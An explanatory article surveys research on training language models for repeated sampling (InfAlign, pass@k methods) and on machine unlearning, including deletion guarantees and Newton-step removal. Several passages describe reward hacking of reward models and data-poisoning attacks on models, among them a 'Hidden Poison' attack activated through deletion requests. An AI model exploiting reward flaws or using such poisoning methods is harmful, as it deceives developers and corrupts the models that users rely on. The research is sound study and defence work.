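Calibration took about 29% of total training time, by the paper's estimate, which assumes 80 passes over the training data. By the same arithmetic, the share would exceed 60% with 20 passes.

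Suresh later co-wrote *CoDistill-GRPO* (Kwon, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which presents a variant of GRPO that trains a small and a large model together, though not for an inference-time procedure. The small model generates the responses that both learn from, and it gets extra reward for responses to which the large model assigns high probability. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a small Qwen model scored 6.0 percentage points higher than with ordinary GRPO. The large model performed nearly as well as with ordinary GRPO and trained about 18% faster.

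### How far the results can be trusted

The judge in the InfAlign experiments matched human preferences on 76% to 78% of pairs, about as often as human raters agree with each other. That still leaves room for error in measuring a gain of 3%. The judge was also trained on the same preference datasets as the reward models, so it may share some of their mistakes.

Shared mistakes matter more here than in ordinary alignment. Best-of-n already tends to pick responses that exploit flaws in the reward model, and exp(10u) puts most of the reward at the top of the scale, so training with it could make the model produce more of these responses.

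Balashankar and colleagues argue that calibration reduces reward hacking. They added a phrase such as "Sure" to the preferred responses in the training data, then tested the reward models on data where the phrase appeared in the rejected responses. Calibrated reward models were more accurate than uncalibrated ones. Calibration alone does not seem to explain this, because it never reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt. The difference may come from ties or from how the researchers trained the calibrated models.

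Estimating ranks from a sample also introduces error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated calibrated reward of every response to a prompt is within √(log(2/δ)/(2K)) of its true value. At K = 100 and 95% confidence, this allows an error of about 0.14, enough to change exp(10u) by a factor of about four. This bound covers the worst case over all responses, but the typical error at the 90th percentile is only 0.03, which changes exp(10u) by about 35%.

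A more serious problem is that any response better than all 100 samples gets a calibrated reward of 1, so the method cannot distinguish a response in the top 1% from one in the top 0.1%. A model trained for a large n will produce many responses that beat all 100 samples.

The developer must also know roughly which procedure will be used. Model B in the earlier example is a good choice for best-of-four but a poor one if attackers will resample it. The theory behind the choice of Φ covers only procedures that reweight responses by rank. This excludes majority voting and tree search, which the paper does not test.

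### Other ways to train for repeated sampling

Most related work concerns mathematics and programming, where software can check whether an answer is correct. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is right. Max@k generalizes this to graded rewards by taking the expected reward of the best of k answers.

At about the same time as InfAlign, another Google team trained a model directly for best-of-n in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024). Their methods raised the best-of-32 accuracy of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, from 26.8% to 30.8% on the MATH benchmark. Balashankar and colleagues point out that the training objective has no KL penalty, so nothing in it preserves the model's abilities on other tasks.

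*The Best of N Worlds* (2025) supports InfAlign's premise that ordinary training can be wrong for a model that will be sampled repeatedly. It reports that reinforcement learning on checkable answers made best-of-n results worse at large n, and proposes training for max@k instead.

In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) draw at least k answers to each problem and reward each answer according to the best scores in the groups of k that contain it. A wrong answer can then earn some credit from a correct one in the same group, which encourages the model to explore. When they trained Gemma 2 9B on MATH, using k = 8 instead of k = 1 raised pass@8 from 37.1% to 42.6% but lowered pass@1 from 22.2% to 20.7%. They recommend reducing k during training to improve both.

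*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) explains why training for pass@k can lower pass@1. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, training for pass@k multiplies that prompt's influence by k(1−p)ᵏ⁻¹. At k = 8, the factor is 3.8 for a prompt the model solves 10% of the time and less than a millionth for one it solves 90% of the time. Easy prompts therefore have almost no influence on training, and if learning the hard prompts interferes with performance on the easy ones, overall pass@1 falls. In five runs with a small Qwen model, training for pass@8 raised pass@8 by 1.65 percentage points and lowered pass@1 by 2.40.

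InfAlign-CTRL should have a similar bias when answers are graded only as right or wrong. All right answers tie with each other, as do all wrong ones, so a right answer has a calibrated reward of 1 − p/2 and a wrong one (1 − p)/2, where p is now the reference model's success rate. After the exp(10u) transformation, the gap between their rewards is about 55 times as large at p = 0.1 as at p = 0.9. With graded rewards and no ties, calibration gives every prompt the same distribution of rewards, so this bias disappears.

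Later work has made training for max@k more stable. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026), Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues reward a response by comparing the average best score of groups that contain it with that of groups that do not. They show that several earlier methods differ from this one only in scaling. Their method's average pass@256 on five mathematics benchmarks was 5.2% higher than that of Walder and Karkhanis's method for one model and 2.4% higher for another. GRPO remained competitive when k was very small.

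*GOPO* (2026) also offers some support for calibration by rank. It replaces the raw rewards in GRPO with rankings, for tasks whose answers software cannot check. When a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on conversations, GOPO reached GRPO's final validation reward in fewer training steps.

*Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, by Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), presents the most direct successor to InfAlign. They note that InfAlign-CTRL handles only procedures like best-of-n, a single reward, and win rate as the goal. Their algorithm removes all three restrictions by going back to the derivative in InfAlign's second equation. At each training step, it estimates this derivative from a few of the current model's responses (eight in their experiments) and uses the estimate as the reward in GRPO.

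For best-of-n, Takakura and colleagues prove that this process converges to the optimal policy if each update is exact, a guarantee that InfAlign's alternating scheme lacks. The proof treats the policy as a distribution that training can adjust freely, not as a neural network. It also requires a concave objective, and the worst-of-n objective is not concave.

Their method is most useful when users want different things. In one test, they trained a model with one reward for short responses and another for long ones. Ordinary GRPO produced medium-length responses that suited neither reward, while the new method produced a mix of short and long responses, so best-of-n could pick either kind. In another test, the new method gave a better trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness than ordinary GRPO under best-of-4, but not on single responses. Their main experiments do not include InfAlign-CTRL,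 so they do not show which method is better for a single reward.

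## How many training examples a model can be made to forget

Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR and California's CCPA let people have their data deleted, but a model trained on the data may still reveal it. In January 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the company behind a photo-storage app to delete both the data of users who had closed their accounts and the models it had built from that data. A developer can always comply by retraining without the withdrawn data, but retraining a large model can take weeks and cost millions of dollars, and new requests keep arriving.

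Machine unlearning aims to produce nearly the same model as retraining, with much less computation. In *Remember What You Want to Forget*, Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021) asked how many examples a model can forget before it does noticeably worse on new data. Suresh is one of the paper's four authors.

### A definition of forgetting

Let S be a training set of n examples and U a set of at most m examples that people want removed. A training algorithm A produces a model A(S) and saves some statistics T(S) about the data. Later, an unlearning algorithm Ā receives U, the model and the statistics, but not the rest of the training set, and outputs a new model. The pair of algorithms is (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every S, every U and every set O of possible models,

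Pr(Ā(U, A(S), T(S)) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · Pr(Ā(∅, A(S∖U), T(S∖U)) ∈ O) + δ,

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. Here S∖U is the training set without U, and ∅ is an empty request. In words, someone who sees only the final model can hardly tell whether the examples were in the training set and later removed, or were never there.

The inequality has the same form as the one in differential privacy, but a differentially private algorithm must hide the influence of any m examples in advance, while an unlearning algorithm is given the examples to remove.

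In the 2021 definition, the unlearning algorithm appears on both sides of the inequality, so the original model can be trained without added noise. An earlier definition, by Ginart and colleagues in 2019, compared the unlearned model with the direct output of training. Developers therefore had to add noise to every model they trained, even if nobody asked for a deletion.

An algorithm that always returned the same useless model would satisfy the definition perfectly, so the paper also sets a standard of accuracy. Let F(w) be the expected loss of a model w on new data, and F\* the lowest loss that any model of the same kind can achieve. The deletion capacity is the largest m for which

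E[ max F(Ā(U, A(S), T(S))) − F\* ] ≤ 0.01,

where the maximum runs over all requests for up to m deletions. The limit of 0.01 is a convention, and any other small constant would do. Because of the maximum, the guarantee must hold even if an adversary sees the data and chooses the most damaging request.

### Why performance on new data matters

Most earlier papers on unlearning measured error on the remaining training examples. Sekhari and colleagues show what this measure misses, using the example of estimating an average. The model is a single number w, and its loss on an example z is (w − z)². The best w for the training data is the average of the examples. To forget some of them, an algorithm can subtract them from the total and divide by the number of examples left. This gives exactly the same result as retraining, so by the training-loss standard the algorithm can delete all but one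 of the examples.

Now suppose the examples come from a fair coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, so the best w for new data is 0.5. The training set has 500 ones and 500 zeros, and an adversary deletes only ones. After 166 deletions, the average of the remaining examples is 334/834, or 0.4005, and the excess error is 0.0099. The 167th deletion lowers the average to 0.3998 and raises the excess error to 0.01005, which is over the limit. If 167 examples chosen at random were deleted instead, the expected excess error would be about 0.00005.

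No algorithm can avoid this problem entirely. Suppose one coin lands heads 60% of the time and another 40%, and 1,000 tosses of each give typical results. Deleting 200 heads from the first coin's record and 200 tails from the second's leaves both records with 400 heads and 400 tails. An algorithm that forgets perfectly must give the same estimate for both coins, so it is at least 0.1 off for one of them, and the excess error for that coin is at least 0.01. Sekhari and colleagues used a similar argument to prove that for some problems the deletion capacity is at most a fixed fraction of n, even if the algorithm can use all the remaining data.

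### Removing examples with one Newton step

Their own algorithm does not need the remaining data. It requires a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards in every direction like a bowl and so has a single lowest point. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters is a standard example. The slope of the loss must also be bounded, and its curvature must not change too abruptly. For a model with d parameters, the algorithm works as follows.

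1. Train on all n examples to find the parameters ŵ with the lowest average loss. Store the Hessian H, the d × d matrix of second derivatives of the average loss at ŵ.
2. When a request arrives, subtract the deleted examples' share of the Hessian: Ĥ = (nH − Σ ∇²f(ŵ, z))/(n − m), where f is the loss and the sum runs over the deleted examples.
3. Take one Newton step: w̄ = ŵ + Ĥ⁻¹ Σ ∇f(ŵ, z)/(n − m), with the sum again over the deleted examples.
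4. Add Gaussian noise to each parameter of w̄, with a standard deviation proportional to (m/n)² · √log(1/δ)/ε.

The gradients of all the training examples sum to zero at ŵ, so the gradients of the remaining examples sum to minus the total for the deleted ones. The algorithm can therefore compute the gradient of the remaining data's loss from the deleted examples alone. The Hessian gives the curvature. A Newton step uses both to treat the loss as quadratic and move to its minimum. In the averaging example the loss is quadratic, so the step gives the same answer as subtracting and dividing.

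For other losses the step misses slightly, by an amount that grows with the square of the distance it has to cover. Removing m examples moves the best parameters by at most 2mL/(λn), where L is the largest slope of the loss and λ its smallest curvature. The Newton step then lands within

2ML²m² / (λ³n²)

of the retrained parameters, where M limits how fast the curvature changes. Leaving constants aside, deleting 1% of the examples moves the best parameters by about 0.01, and the step gets to within about 0.0001 of the new optimum.

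The noise only has to hide this small error. Differential privacy adds noise without using information about which examples will be deleted, so its noise must hide the model's whole movement, which is of order m/n. Noise of standard deviation σ in each of d parameters shifts the model by about σ√d. To keep the damage below a fixed limit, differential privacy needs √d · m/n to stay small, which allows about n/d^(1/2) deletions. The Newton method needs √d · (m/n)² to stay small, which allows about n/d^(1/4). With a million examples and 10,000 parameters, the Newton method allows about 100,000 deletions and differential privacy about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. A stricter guarantee, meaning a smaller ε, also reduces the Newton method's capacity less, in proportion to √ε instead of ε.

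For some problems, an algorithm that ignores which examples it is deleting cannot forget even one example unless n is at least of order √d/ε. This shows that unlearning is strictly easier than differential privacy.

The paper's title refers to a paradox in the method. To make a model forget examples, the developer must store information about the training data, and someone must supply the unwanted examples again when they are to be deleted. Keeping them until then is risky because, as Newatia, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, the risk of breaches and attacks grows the longer data are stored. The researchers study how to unlearn examples that are no longer available.

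The method has other limits. Adding a penalty on large parameters extends it to losses that are convex but not strongly convex, but it doesn't cover the non-convex losses of neural networks. All deletion requests must arrive together. After a deletion, the stored Hessian is still the one computed at the old parameters, which the deleted examples helped to determine, and the guarantee covers only the released model. Storage is the most obvious obstacle for large models. The Hessian of a model with 10,000 parameters has 100 million entries, which is manageable. With a billion parameters, it has 10¹⁸ entries, which take up about four million terabytes at four bytes each.

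### Tighter bounds and the need for storage

Sekhari and colleagues left open whether anyone could improve on n/d^(1/4). Kamath, one of the four authors, has since helped to show that it is possible if storage and computation are free. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, let the unlearning algorithm keep the whole training set and asked how low the excess error can go. Up to a factor that depends on the shape of the loss, the answer is

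1/n + (m/n)² · e^(−2ε/(d+2)).

The 1/n term is the error from learning from a limited sample, and the rest is the error added by unlearning. Retraining from scratch adds (m/n)² however many parameters the model has, so it can tolerate losing a fixed share of the data. The dependence on d in the 2021 result therefore comes from the Newton method's noise. Nobody yet knows the best possible rate for an algorithm with limited storage or computing time.

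The exponential factor gives a large saving over retraining only when ε is comparable to d. With 10,000 parameters, saving half requires an ε of about 3,470. A guarantee that lets probabilities differ by a factor of e^3470 is worthless, so for large models retraining is essentially optimal at any useful ε.

The way Regehr and colleagues achieve the saving also shows how weak the guarantee is when ε is large. After a deletion request, their algorithm usually returns a model very close to the original, which the deleted examples helped to shape. To make this permissible, it sometimes returns a random model from a wider region when there is no request. The region is just large enough to contain any original model that a permitted deletion could have started from, so an observer can never be sure that a deletion took place.

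The same paper improves the error bound for the Newton method by reducing the part that doesn't depend on noise from order m/n to order (m/n)². When 1% of the data is deleted, m/n is 0.01 and (m/n)² is 0.0001.

Other recent work is relevant to the title's paradox. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) considers algorithms that receive only the trained model and the examples to forget. For example, a model might classify numbers as positive or negative and store only the smallest positive example from its training set. If that example is 5 in two training sets, training produces the same model on both, even if the next smallest is 6 in one and 90 in the other. If someone withdraws the 5, the model should store 6 in the first case and 90 in the second, but an algorithm given only the model and the 5 cannot determine which.

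They proved that for a common type of linear classifier, the hard-margin support vector machine, no useful algorithm of this kind can guarantee any finite ε across all datasets, even for a single deletion. They also measured how much information about the data must be kept for such unlearning to work. For threshold classifiers like the one above, with n examples drawn from N possible values, ordinary training retains about log(N/n) bits, while supporting up to m deletions takes on the order of m · log(N/n) bits. With a million possible values and 1,000 examples, that is about 10 bits for ordinary training and on the order of 1,000 bits for 100 deletions. In such cases a developer has to store extra statistics about the data to support deletions, although these can be much smaller than a Hessian.

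For deletion requests that arrive one after another, Regehr and colleagues point to a 2021 method by Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi. Its error and its running time per deletion do not grow over long sequences of deletions. However, the method needs access to the remaining data, and its error guarantee is for the training loss, which can be misleading, as the coin example shows.

Guarantees for non-convex models are rarer. Mu and Klabjan's "rewind" method has one, but Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) write in *Ascent Fails to Forget* that it requires either storing earlier states of the whole model or a great deal of computation. In *Learning to Unlearn*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a small neural network to predict the parameters that retraining would produce. They bound how much the loss can exceed that of the retrained model, for logistic regression and for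 simple neural networks. A similar loss doesn't show that the model has forgotten anything, though, and their bound doesn't establish whether an observer could detect the deleted example.

### Forgetting a concept

A developer may want to remove something that a model has learned from many examples at once. For instance, a classifier of face photos might rely on a person's gender to predict hair colour. No particular photos are responsible, and deleting some of them would leave the same pattern in the rest. Retraining on the remaining data is the standard for judging whether examples have been unlearned, but here it could teach the model to rely on gender again.

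*Concept Forgetting via Label Annealing* (Panda, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for classifiers. Its method, LAN, gives every training example a new label by redistributing the original labels based on the model's current predictions. It then fine-tunes the model on the relabelled data and repeats both steps with the updated predictions. Unlike the Newton method, LAN keeps using all the examples and changes what the model learns from them.

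Success is measured by "concept violation", which is lower the more thoroughly the model has forgotten the concept. LAN reduced it by 85% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 73% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and 69% on CelebA (celebrity faces), while accuracy stayed high. These figures show that much of the unwanted behaviour disappeared from the models' predictions, whereas an (ε, δ) guarantee limits what anyone could infer from the model by any test.

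Confusing the removal of a whole concept with the removal of specific examples can cause problems. *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning* (2024) examines cases in which the examples to forget are only part of a wider concept. Removing the whole concept is difficult because related examples outside the request are hard to unlearn. When only the listed examples should be removed, the model may represent them so similarly to the related ones that forgetting one group damages the other.

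Language models need a different technique because they generate text instead of choosing among a few labels. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2025) use the model's own ability to recognise text about a concept to adjust its parameters so that it becomes less likely to write such text.

### Where unlearning fails in neural networks

Without practical guarantees for deep networks, developers rely on methods that seem to work in tests. Kamath and Sekhari helped check eight of these methods in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024). In data poisoning, an attacker alters a small part of the training data to change how the model behaves. If a method makes the model forget the altered examples, the effects of the attack should disappear.

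The researchers poisoned between 1.5% and 2.5% of the training data for ResNet-18, an image classifier, and at least 1.5% of the data for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They then gave each unlearning method the full list of poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computation used in the original training. No method matched retraining across all the attacks. The simplest method, further training on the clean data, worked fairly well against an attack meant to lower overall accuracy. When 1,250 of 50,000 images were poisoned, it raised accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. But it usually failed against attacks that made the model misclassify particular images chosen by the attacker.

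One of the attacks also serves as a sensitive test of forgetting. The researchers add faint random noise to some training images and record it. After unlearning, they check whether the model's gradients on the clean versions of those images still correlate with the recorded noise. A model never trained on the noisy images would show no correlation. Most of the methods looked successful under the usual test, which uses a model's loss on an example to predict whether that example was in the training set, but the noise test showed that none of them had fully removed the images.

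Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two explanations and support them with experiments on simpler linear models. The first is that poisoned examples move a model further than ordinary ones do, so undoing their effect takes more steps than the budget allows. The second is that these examples move the model in directions that clean examples barely affect, so further training on clean data cannot move it back.

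Another popular method, gradient ascent, reverses training by changing the model to do worse on the examples it should forget. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues argue that this is often the wrong goal. If the deleted examples are a random sample, a model retrained without them should do about as well on them as on new data, so a model that has become bad at them is unlike the retrained one. With 1,000 such examples, the chance that the retrained model's accuracy on them differs from its accuracy on new data by five percentage points or more is at most 1.4%.

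In their tests on image classifiers, gradient ascent usually either ruined the model or hardly changed it, even when they combined it with further training on the remaining data. For logistic regression, they proved that the combined method can end up further from the retrained model than the original model was.

An attacker can use even perfect unlearning against a developer. Acharya, Kamath and Sekhari, Suresh's co-authors on the 2021 paper, helped devise such an attack in Di, Douglas and colleagues' *Hidden Poison*. The attacker contributes poisoned examples along with others that cancel their effect, so the trained model behaves normally. The attacker then asks the developer to delete the cancelling examples. An algorithm that honours the request exactly produces the model that retraining without them would have given, with the poison now active.
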